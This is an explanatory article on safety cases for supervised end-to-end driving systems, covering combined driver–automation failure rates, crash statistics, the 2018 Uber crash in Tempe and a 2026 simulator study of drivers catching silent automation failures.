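# Safety cases for supervised end-to-end driving: evaluating driver and automation together

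## Supervised end-to-end driving and what its safety case must show

In supervised end-to-end driving, a learned model steers, brakes and accelerates for a whole trip while a human driver watches the road and takes over when the model makes a mistake. "End-to-end" means that engineers train the neural network as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving path or control commands. "Supervised" means that the driver stays responsible throughout. The best-known example is Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which Tesla renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026. Rivian has announced a similar system, as has Mercedes-Benz with the chip maker NVIDIA.

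All of these systems are Level 2 on the driving automation scale defined by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises at all times. Much simpler systems that keep a car in its motorway lane are also Level 2, so the industry informally calls the newer ones "L2++". The label does not change who is responsible.

### A trip, and who does what

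*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an ordinary city trip with FSD (Supervised). The driver enters a destination, as for normal route guidance, and starts the system. The model then handles steering, acceleration, braking, lane choice and intersections until the car arrives. The car's cameras deliver a new picture of the surroundings about every 28 milliseconds.

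The driver has to watch the road, anticipate what the car is about to do and be ready to take control at once. The car provides some cues. Before a merge, for instance, the steering wheel starts to turn, the planned path appears on the screen and the car creeps forward, which gives an attentive driver a moment to intervene. An intervention is a takeover or correction while the automation is running. Drivers have many occasions to intervene, such as when the car hesitates, prepares too late for a turn across several lanes or misreads a speed sign.

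Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the car performs 100% of the "dynamic driving task", the standard term for the moment-to-moment work of driving. This is imprecise, because the task also includes watching for hazards and responding to them, and at Level 2 the driver does part of that work throughout the trip.

The driver's share of the task is hardest during a silent failure, when the automation errs and the driver gets no warning. According to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driver interfaces, this happens when the system's picture of the world, or its plan, does not match the real hazard on the road, so it issues no request to take over. For example, a car that has not detected a motorcycle cannot warn the driver about it. The driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and warns the driver or restricts the feature if not.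 The driver, driving automation, driver monitoring system and interface together make up the human–automation pair.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch. Waymo's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, operate within a fixed service area, which Waymo enlarges as it confirms from its data that the cars can cope. If the system meets something it cannot handle, it must bring the car to a safe stop. Waymo also decides where and in what conditions its cars run. With a supervised system, the owner makes many of those decisions trip by trip, and may well use the system on easy roads and switch it off on hard ones. The two kinds of fleet can therefore differ greatly in exposure, meaning the distance driven and the mix of roads, weather, hours and drivers.

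### How the model learns, and why its errors are hard to list

Older automated-driving software was a chain of modules that detected objects, predicted how they would move, and planned a path. Engineers wrote many of the rules by hand. In 2024, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of such code with a single network in version 12 of FSD. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly train such networks in two stages.

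End-to-end driving systems first learn by imitation. Cars in the fleet record camera images and what their human drivers did, and the network learns to predict steering and acceleration from the images. It drives like a competent person in common situations because they make up most of the data. Rare situations have few examples, and people handle them inconsistently, so the network has little to copy.

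Reinforcement learning then trains the network on situations it handles poorly. Engineers collect difficult cases from the fleet, generate more in simulation (abrupt cut-ins, odd layouts at roadworks) and adjust the network using a reward for larger safety margins, smoother driving and less need for intervention. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this stage could take a model beyond human performance, though they grant that reward design, simulator realism and computing power all limit the gain. Interventions also serve as safety evidence, so a developer who trains a model to provoke fewer of them and then reports fewer has shown that the training worked, but not that the car became safer.

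An engineer looking for errors in a rule-based system can read the rules and see, for example, that none covers a lane shifted by traffic cones. Nobody can write a rule for everything, and rule-based cars also failed in rare situations. An end-to-end model has no such rules to inspect. In *UniSTPA*, a proposed safety analysis method for these models, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain why the usual tools fall short. Fault trees and similar techniques assume that some component fails and trace the consequences, but an end-to-end model can make an error without any component failing. The cause may be a kind of scene that the developers left out of the training set, a bias in how they prepared the data, or an objective that rewarded the wrong thing, and the error may go unnoticed until a car meets the situation.

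A high score on one set of simulated scenes does not guarantee a high score on another. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two published end-to-end models, LEAD and SimLingo, with reported scores of 94.70 and 85.07 out of 100 on a standard benchmark. Both were run through 100 new scenes in the same simulator: 75 work zones, 10 pedestrians stepping into the road and 15 people hidden behind a vehicle or a corner. Their scores fell to 39.95 and 41.00. In one scene, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child is in LEAD's camera view for 1.2 seconds before the impact; the car brakes, speeds up again and hits the child at 20.7 km/h. LEAD also ran a red light on three of its 34 routes in clear daylight and on none of its 66 routes in fog or storm, although a safety engineer would probably have looked for such failures in bad weather first. These are research models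 without a driver, and the scenes were deliberately hazardous, so the results do not give a crash rate for production cars.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, divide it into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and the rationale that connects the two. The rationale is easy to neglect. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that a manufacturer must now explain how each document required by standards contributes to safety, because collecting the documents is no longer enough to justify a release. The argument also applies only to the stated environment, so one made for dry motorways does not cover driving through a town in the snow.

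One small claim in a safety case might be that, on city streets in daylight, a supervised car does not enter a junction against a red light. The argument could be that either the model stops the car, or the driver notices that it is not slowing and brakes in time. For the model, the evidence might be a count of red lights on test drives and of the stops the car made. For the driver, it would have to come from ordinary people who have used the system for some weeks and then face a car that unexpectedly fails to slow. The safety case must also show that the lights the model misses are not the same ones that drivers miss, as they might be when low sun blinds both the camera and the driver. Even with all of this evidence, the claim is only likely to be true, because arguments in safety cases are usually inductive, as Wagner and Carlan note, and new evidence can overturn them.

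Safety engineers for road vehicles use a few standards. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should consider, with many prompts for engineers to check their work against. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because perception, decision-making or the specification was inadequate, or because people misused the system. ISO 21448 therefore applies when a model misses a red light through a working camera, and when a driver relies on the car and looks at a phone.

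### A safety argument with no driver in it

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply the form to AV2.0, the end-to-end driving system of the British company Wayve, where one of them works. Their top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They replace this with the more tangible claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a supporting claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They divide the argument into fifteen stages of the product's life, from setting requirements through testing to monitoring after release. They examine each stage under six headings borrowed from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. A complete case would have at least 150 parts. The form also has a place for "defeaters", objections that the developers must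 either answer or openly accept as remaining risk.

Chen and colleagues make claims about the quality of the requirements and training data, how the company analyses incidents, and the retesting that follows a software change. Under the heading "man", they consider only the people who build and test the car. The evidence there consists of the CVs of test managers, developers and testers, which assessors check against criteria for a suitably qualified and experienced person. They make no claims about a customer at the wheel, such as how long the customer keeps watching, how reliably driver monitoring detects a lapse, or how fast the customer takes over.

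The omission is not a mistake for their purpose, because they wrote about self-driving vehicles. They took the stages after release from ISO/TS 5083, a specification for Levels 3 and 4, where nobody has to supervise while the system drives. The omission becomes a fault only if a manufacturer uses the same argument for a supervised car.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions in plain language. The user may tell the car to overtake or reverse, and the case has to show that the model follows safe instructions and rejects dangerous ones. None of the five system functions from which Yu and colleagues derive their goals concerns a driver who watches and intervenes. Their top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the context they give for it includes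 the CARLA simulator. When Sahu and colleagues ran SimLingo in CARLA, it collided with something on 45 of their 100 routes. "In CARLA" is therefore much too wide a context for that goal, and the case would need either a narrower one or a better model.

A manufacturer can't just add a chapter on the driver to an argument of this sort, because its top claim is that the car is acceptably safe by itself. A supervised car does not have to be, since the driver is there to catch its errors, and improving the car can make the car and driver together less safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. One dangerous error then goes uncorrected every million miles. If an update makes the errors ten times rarer but the driver, with far less to do, misses one in 50, an error goes uncorrected every 500,000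 miles. That is twice as often as before, although a safety case about the vehicle alone would show a tenfold improvement. Only a study of drivers together with their cars can measure whether drivers really become that much less attentive.

### The proposal of Nebot and Berrio Perez

Nebot and Berrio Perez propose that a credible safety case for FSD (Supervised) should evaluate the combined human–automation system, with clearly defined baselines, outcomes separated by severity, and leading indicators. They treat the two as one unit because safety depends both on how well the model drives and on how well the person monitors and intervenes. Driver monitoring, the interface and the pattern of interventions are therefore part of the system being evaluated.

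The baseline is the driving with which the pair is compared, and its definition should specify the vehicle, driver, road and conditions. Companies have mostly used average human driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez object that this average includes bad drivers, drunk drivers and many old cars without modern safety equipment. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. By their estimate, Tesla's collision figures make the system look about seven times safer than the average US driver, but only 1.7 times safer than a Tesla driven manually. They also warn that early users may be more attentive than most and may stick to easier roads and better weather, in which case the software gets credit for the effects of those conditions. They concede that a fair baseline is hard to obtain, because people want the system to beat a good driver, but the drivers it will replace vary widely in age and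 skill.

Crash severity matters because supervised systems can reduce some types of crash and leave others largely unchanged. Minor collisions far outnumber serious ones, so a system that prevented half of all minor collisions but no deaths would still substantially reduce the total. Separate counts for each severity level make this visible, provided that readers know how each source defines the levels. Tesla, for example, classifies a collision as major when an airbag or other restraint deployed.

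A leading indicator is a measurable event that happens more often than crashes and is meant to predict them. Nebot and Berrio Perez name interventions and near-miss proxies, which are measured signs of a narrowly avoided collision, such as hard braking or a short time to collision. They want these because crashes alone give a poor picture of where a system is prone to trouble. They also want the assessment to document where the system outperforms a normal driver and how both regions could shift with each software update. Wagner and Carlan instead count near hits, along with crashes, as lagging indicators and reserve "leading" for measures such as the failure rate of perception. They add that confidence in an indicator has to come from continually comparing its predictions with what happened, a condition that applies under either usage. Interventions are hard to validate this way because their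 number falls both when the model improves and when drivers stop paying attention.

Nebot and Berrio Perez would also break the results down by type of user, since young drivers, commuters and older people differ in their ordinary risk and in their ability to supervise. Their proposals are sensible, but they only list what to measure. They set no thresholds, do not say how many near misses should count as much as a crash, and do not state the top-level claim that the measurements would support. A manufacturer that collected all these measurements would still need an argument to turn them into a safety case.

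### Counting rare events

Leading indicators are appealing partly because crash rates depend on luck. Two identical fleets that drive the same roads for a year can have different numbers of crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a constant underlying rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A fleet with 100 crashes thus has an uncertainty of about 10% either way, and the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from roughly 81 to 122. With four crashes, it runs from about 1.1 to 10.2. The common shortcut of taking two standard deviations on either side would give 0 to 8, which understates the upper limit. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes the same objection to earlier estimates of the mileage an automated fleet needs, because they rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers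 of crashes.

Even a record with no crashes puts an upper bound on the crash rate. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate after n crash-free miles is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles (three divided by the rate) without a death. One death would raise the distance to about 431 million miles. Strictly, the calculation should use fatal crashes, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent.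 For an event that happens once in 10,000 miles, the same calculation gives only 30,000 miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, concluded from calculations like these that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Supervised systems are better placed, since a large customer fleet covers distances that no test fleet could. But the calculation assumes that nothing changes as the miles accumulate, whereas a new version of the model changes the system being measured, and so does a driver who has grown used to the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even when all the miles count as relevant is overoptimistic. More miles also do not correct a poor baseline, since they only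 narrow the interval around the fleet's own rate, on the roads and in the weather that its drivers chose.

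## The 2019 safety argument for road testing with a safety driver

Companies that develop driverless cars test them on public roads with a safety driver, a trained employee who watches the prototype drive and takes over when it makes a mistake. A safety case for such testing has to cover the safety driver too, because nobody claims that an unfinished prototype is safe by itself. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) outline such a case, treating the safety driver and the test vehicle as a combined system. They suggest a similar analysis for highly capable production cars that still need a driver.

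### Three claims about supervision

Koopman and Osyk ask a developer to support three claims: that the supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time, that the supervisor manages the failure adequately, and that the automation's failure profile is compatible with effective human supervision. The failure profile is the mix of failures the automation produces and how often each occurs.

Supervisors must respond correctly as well as stay alert, because one who looks up in time can still do the wrong thing, such as swerving into an occupied lane. Recordings of where supervisors look during their shifts might provide evidence of alertness, and closed-course exercises with unannounced faults might show whether they manage failures well.

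The claim about the failure profile concerns the machine, but it must be judged against human limits. If a car jerks towards oncoming traffic and leaves half a second to react, training can't make the supervisor fast enough. A car that fails once a year is also hard to supervise, because its supervisor has probably stopped expecting it to fail. Supervisability is the degree to which a person can catch a given system's failures, and it depends on the type and timing of those failures as well as their number. A developer therefore can't rely on evidence that supervisors stayed alert with one version of the software when testing later versions, because a car that behaves differently may hold their attention less well.

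### The combined failure rate

If the automation fails f times per mile and the supervisor leaves a fraction u of those failures uncorrected, the rate of uncorrected failures is f × u per mile. Koopman and Osyk include this product in the total failure rate of the combined system.

Supervisors can also create hazards of their own. One might brake hard for a shadow that the car had rightly ignored, and a lorry might then run into the back of the car. If such harmful interventions occur h times per mile, the hazard rate of the pair is:

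H = f × u + h

The term h covers only driver interventions that create a hazard in situations the automation would have handled safely. A driver's botched response to a real automation failure already counts in u. H is a rate of hazards, not crashes, so it includes running a red light at an empty junction even when no crash follows.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers, with h left at zero. The first row is the original automation, and the others are possible later versions. For example, in the fourth row the automation fails a tenth as often, but the pair's hazards double because the supervisor misses one failure in 500 instead of one in 10,000.

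| Automation fails once every | Supervisor misses | Pair has one hazard every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 500 | 500,000 miles |
| 119,000 miles | all | 119,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | all | 1,000,000 miles |

### When better automation makes the pair less safe

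Ignoring harmful interventions, the pair becomes less safe whenever u rises by a larger factor than f falls. In the example, f fell by a factor of 10 and u rose by a factor of 20. If the supervisor had missed one failure in 1,000 after the update, the pair would have been as safe as before. If the supervisor had missed one in 2,000, the pair would have been twice as safe as before.

The same condition also applies to gradual change. If u is proportional to f^(−k), then f × u is proportional to f^(1 − k), and the reversal occurs when k is greater than 1. In the example, k is about 1.3 for the two versions.

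The reversal would end once the supervisor missed every failure. If u kept rising along the same curve, it would reach 1 when the automation failed about once every 119,000 miles. The supervisor would then contribute nothing, and the pair would produce over eight times as many hazards as at the start. Further improvements in the automation would reduce the pair's hazards proportionally, but the pair would return to one hazard per million miles only when the automation alone achieved that rate. These distances depend entirely on the assumed curve. Koopman and Osyk say only that human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so a supervisor finds it harder to assure safety as the automation matures.

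The reversal doesn't occur if driver monitoring keeps u low, or if the car detects its own failures and warns the supervisor early enough to respond. It also matters which failures an update removes. If it removes only hesitations at junctions, which supervisors nearly always handle, f falls a lot but f × u hardly changes, and the smoother ride may make supervisors less attentive to everything else. An update that removes the failures supervisors tend to miss helps much more, even if it barely changes f.

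Harmful interventions limit how safe a driver and automation can be together. If they occur once every ten million miles, no improvement in the automation can bring the pair's rate of harm below that unless supervisors also intervene less often or more skilfully. A pair that has become less safe may still be safer than a person driving alone, so a developer needs to compare it with that baseline as well as with the previous version.

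### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own developmental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

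The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the system switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

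The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the car would have had to brake harder than Uber allowed to avoid the woman. Uber had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the safety driver during that second, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

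Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with such emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and did not look up for 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

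The claim of alertness was plainly false on this trip, but the failure profile was also poor. The silent one-second pause used up most of the time left after the system recognised the emergency, so a supervisor would have had to rely on sight alone. Even a watchful supervisor would have faced a difficult decision, because Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The woman came into an attentive driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a bend, and the driver would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to stop short of her. Waiting a second or two to see whether the car would slow down would have used up nearly all of that time.

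The safety driver had good credentials, but they were not good evidence that she was alert. She had completed a three-week training programme, which included closed-course exercises with moving pedestrian dummies, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Recordings from the camera that faced her would have been good evidence, but Uber's managers rarely looked at such footage, and the NTSB found no sign that they had watched hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. That number can't be turned into a rate, because Uber kept no record of the checks that found nothing.

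Uber had also removed two layers of protection. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, partly to run more cars. In the model, if a second person catches nine in ten of the failures that the driver misses, removing that person makes u ten times larger. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its standard emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

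A single crash cannot show that u rises as f falls, so the NTSB drew on research by Davies and Parasuraman, who found in 1982 that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a machine that usually works. This explanation only partly fits the facts. The show was already playing when she reached the public road, so her attention did not drift during this trip, although she may have learned from 73 uneventful laps that she could safely look at a phone.

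Uber's records also contain a possible harmful intervention. When an oncoming vehicle entered a test car's lane, the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. Whether this counts toward h depends on whether the automation would have avoided the oncoming vehicle, which the record does not show.

### Where the product misleads

The product f × u is exact if u is the fraction missed among the failures that occur on the road. Developers can rarely measure that fraction because misses are so uncommon, so they will be tempted to multiply f measured on the road by u measured in an experiment. The result is wrong if failures cluster in situations where supervisors are most likely to miss them.

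Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car fails once per 1,000 miles overall, and that a tenth of its miles but half of its failures occur at night. Its drivers miss one failure in 1,000 by day and one in 100 at night. A developer who averages the drivers' performance over all miles gets about one missed failure in 526, or one hazard per 526,000 miles. The correct figure is about one per 182,000 miles, because half of the failures happen at night, when drivers are ten times as likely to miss them.

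Road testing has a related weakness. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object that the statistics behind it assume random, independent failures, although some failures are neither, and that simply accumulating miles is likely to miss the unusual cases that matter most. Before the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that distance without a death would show only that the rate of fatal crashes was below about one per 187,000 miles, which is a very weak assurance. The capability the system lacked was an ordinary one, since Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Its absence led to a death when the driver was also looking away.

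Software updates break the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that the assumption may still be a reasonable first approximation if the whole vehicle's reliability depends largely on conventional safety subsystems, which contain no machine learning, and these stay the same across updates. A human supervisor doesn't meet this condition, because the supervisor's reliability changes along with the software. The developer can instead treat the failure rates before and after an update as two related unknowns and estimate them together. For a supervised car, the developer would also have to estimate u before and after the update in this way.

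The time available also varies from one failure to the next. Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people can react in a fraction of a second at best, but may need tens of seconds to think through a complex situation. A value of u measured when drivers had five seconds to respond would be far too optimistic for the last two seconds in Tempe. Developers therefore need a separate u for each type of failure, and the hazard rate becomes the sum of the products for all types, plus h.

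### From employees to customers

Koopman applies the argument to consumer cars. He notes that a Level 4 test vehicle with a safety driver is hard to tell apart from an advanced Level 2 car, because in both a person watches the automation and is supposed to step in. But the supervisors differ more than the cars do. Uber screened its operators' driving records, tested them after training, and told them to hover with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, while a customer may only have accepted the terms on a screen.

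Customers also have some advantages over the employee, though. They are on their way somewhere and don't have to drive the same loop night after night. A good driver monitoring system also warns an inattentive customer at once, while Uber's camera only recorded its operator. We therefore can't tell from the Tempe crash whether u is higher or lower for customers. The crash does suggest that training and instructions are not enough to keep u low, and investigators have also found inattentive drivers in crashes of consumer cars.

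Koopman's main example is a hypothetical car designed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one. But if it has stopped at 999 in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver will be ready when it runs the next. According to Koopman, drivers learn from experience which of the car's abilities to trust, and they respond most slowly when a trusted ability fails. Drivers would then be least likely to catch the rarest failures.

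A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a car misjudges motorway exits once every 100 miles, and its driver, who knows the problem well, misses one such error in 10,000. The car also runs a stop sign once every 100,000 miles, and the driver misses one in five of these errors. Exits then cause one hazard per million miles and stop signs cause two. Stop signs account for two thirds of the hazards but only about one in a thousand failures, so a count of all interventions would consist almost entirely of exits.

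Koopman says that a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none. If the car ignores all traffic lights, the driver knows that handling them is the driver's job. He calls a predictable and easily understood boundary like this a limitation. He uses "misbehaviour" for something an ordinary driver cannot be expected to correct, such as a sudden swerve. He regards a misbehaviour as a design defect, for which nobody should blame the driver. A warning that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" does not help, because the driver still does not know what to look for.

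This standard is hard for an end-to-end model to meet, because it has no written rules from which engineers could derive clear-cut limitations. The manufacturer therefore relies more on driver monitoring. Koopman wants the monitoring to manage attention as well as measure it. The system should help drivers stay attentive, make the car drive more cautiously when they aren't, and bring it to a safe stop if they don't respond. After a crash that investigators attribute to inattention, he would ask whether the monitoring had detected the lapse and whether the car had then done anything to reduce the risk.

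He argues persuasively for the direction of the effect but does not measure its size. A driver who is slower at the thousandth stop sign might still be fast enough, or might miss one in five or one in fifty. These possibilities lead to very different hazard rates, and telling them apart requires experiments in which the automation fails without warning.

### What becomes of controllability

Car engineers had a term for the driver's contribution long before they built supervised automation. Controllability is the ability of the people in danger to avoid harm by reacting correctly and in time. British guidelines for vehicle software used the concept in the 1990s, and ISO 26262 adopted it. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, write the standard's measure of risk as:

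R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is the frequency of a hazardous event, C is its controllability and S is the severity of the harm. An engineer who judges that most drivers could control a fault may therefore assign it a lower risk. For example, if the power steering cuts out, a driver who already has both hands on the wheel can usually hold the car in its lane.

Monkhouse and colleagues explain that this credit assumes the driver is part of the control loop and therefore always aware of the situation. That was reasonable for the electronics of the 1990s, but automation undermines it, because research on human factors suggests that drivers of automated cars may be worse at spotting hazards, reacting to them and taking back control. The first published version of the guidance that became ISO 21448 covered systems whose drivers must stay vigilant, but it did not solve the problem because it proposed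 the same method of classifying risk as ISO 26262.

Controllability corresponds roughly to 1 − u in the model of the combined failure rate. Under supervised automation, it depends on how the car has behaved over the past weeks, so it is no longer a fixed property of the hazard. It also depends on f, so the risk formula can mislead. An engineer who records that an update has made a failure ten times rarer, but leaves the controllability rating unchanged, will report a lower risk even when the driver and automation together have become less safe. The rating would have to come from drivers who are used to the new version.

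The original guidelines showed the driver's control of the car as a single element in a diagram. Monkhouse and colleagues divide it into three levels taken from a 1985 model of driving: strategy, such as choosing a route; manoeuvring, such as negotiating a junction; and control, meaning immediate steering and braking. A person or a machine may perform each level. Monkhouse and colleagues also add a step in which the person or machine compares observations with expectations and updates its picture of the road.

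Monkhouse and colleagues found a stark difference between how people and machines perceive the same surroundings, and they wanted to use it to find hazards. In Tempe, for example, a person would have seen a woman walking steadily across the road, whereas the system registered a series of new objects and classified most of them as stationary or driving along the next lane. An analyst who compared the two views in advance might have asked what happens when the system's label for an object changes. Monkhouse and colleagues tried their model on three driver assistance systems and concluded that it had potential, but that analysts would also need a method for using it.

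Monkhouse's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), provides a method and a pattern for the safety argument. The method builds on STPA, a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control and can therefore include human behaviour. One of her examples is a highway assist system. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, breaks driving down into "behavioural competencies", and records whether the driver or the system is responsible for each. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, such as steering when the car should not, and works out scenarios in which they would lead to a loss.

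In a supervised car, one unsafe action would be that neither the model nor the driver brakes for a red light. The model might have missed the light. The driver might have seen it and assumed the car was about to stop, or tried to brake too late. A fault analysis of the car alone could find the missed light but not the driver's mistaken assumption, which arises only because the driver and the model share the task.

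Monkhouse's argument pattern has four main goals and comes with a four-step assurance process, so that the analysis of shared control feeds into the safety case. Manufacturers can use the pattern to argue about hazards that arise between the driver and the system, which the vehicle-only arguments of Chen and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues have no place for. Monkhouse applied it to an automatic lane-keeping system, which lets the driver stop watching until it issues a takeover request. Supervising an end-to-end model is harder for the driver because the model may never issue one.

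Monkhouse also tested her approach with engineers at Oxbotica, a British developer of driverless vehicles. She describes the result as a proof of concept and says that further work must test whether it is practical for engineers developing a product. The approach would not supply a value for u even if it proved practical.

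## A 2026 simulator experiment on silent failures

Experimenters can choose when an automated car fails, so they can count how often drivers catch a silent failure. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology and made the automation fail in every automated run. Each time, the car steered towards the side of a motorcycle and would have hit it if the driver had done nothing. The researchers measured how the drivers responded and asked them after each run how much control they felt they had.

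The ethical principle of "meaningful human control" requires that an automated system respond to the reasons of the people involved, and that responsibility for its actions always be traceable to at least one person. For a supervised car, George and colleagues take this to mean, among other things, that drivers are able to control the outcome, have the authority to do so, and know that they are responsible. Drivers are legally responsible even when these conditions aren't met, so they may take the blame for a crash they had no real chance of preventing.

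### Eight failures in fourteen minutes

The participants were students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36. They wore a virtual-reality headset and steered with a motorised wheel that could turn by itself or push back. They had no pedals. The car kept to 50 km/h while other traffic drove at 40 km/h, so the participants repeatedly had to pull out into the oncoming lane to overtake. Each run covered 1.4 km of a two-lane country road and lasted about 103 seconds. After one run without automation, each person drove eight with it, four in each of two control modes, in random order.

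Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, and the driver can feel the automation's push and correct it at any moment. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. In the simulator, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, a light touch. It gradually resumed once the torque had stayed below that level for a second. Neither mode gave any warning.

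The automation followed a recorded path. To simulate the failure, the researchers made this path cut across a motorcyclist's, as if the car had not detected the motorcycle. They varied the motorcycle's place in the traffic from run to run so that drivers could not learn where to expect it.

### How the drivers responded

Under shared control, drivers responded sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations, and took over more often, by 1.37 standard deviations. Their strongest turn of the wheel was gentler by 0.57 standard deviations. Their minimum time to collision (the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed or direction) was slightly longer, by 0.35 standard deviations.

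These figures show that drivers did better in one mode than in the other, but not how well they did in either. George and colleagues do not report reaction times in seconds, or how many drivers hit the motorcycle or failed to intervene. The paper therefore does not give the fraction of failures that drivers miss, which a safety engineer needs for the combined failure-rate model, but someone could calculate it from the public data.

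Some of the advantage of shared control may also come from how takeovers were defined. Timing started when the automation began to turn the wheel sharply. Under shared control, it stopped when the driver's force opposed the automation's, and under traded control, when the driver gained authority over the steering. A driver holding the wheel straight opposes the automation as soon as it starts to turn, perhaps before noticing the motorcycle. Each new instance of opposing force also counted as a takeover under shared control, which would inflate the number of takeovers.

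A survey of owners nevertheless points the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, asked owners of partly automated cars what they would do in situations that make most drivers nervous. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose cars let them adjust the steering without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. What people say they would do is weak evidence, and these owners may differ from others in ways unrelated to the steering.

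### What drivers felt, and what they did

After each automated run, the Delft participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". George and colleagues had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and the data confirmed one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car followed a fixed path, so this feeling came from how the engineers had tuned the steering.

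Another link was statistically significant but opposite to the prediction. Drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control. Complacency might explain this, since people who feel in control may watch less closely, but it doesn't fit the finding that shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. George and colleagues also suggest that late corrections have to be large, which may make drivers feel more in control than small early ones do. The result may also be a fluke. With fifteen independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than half the time.

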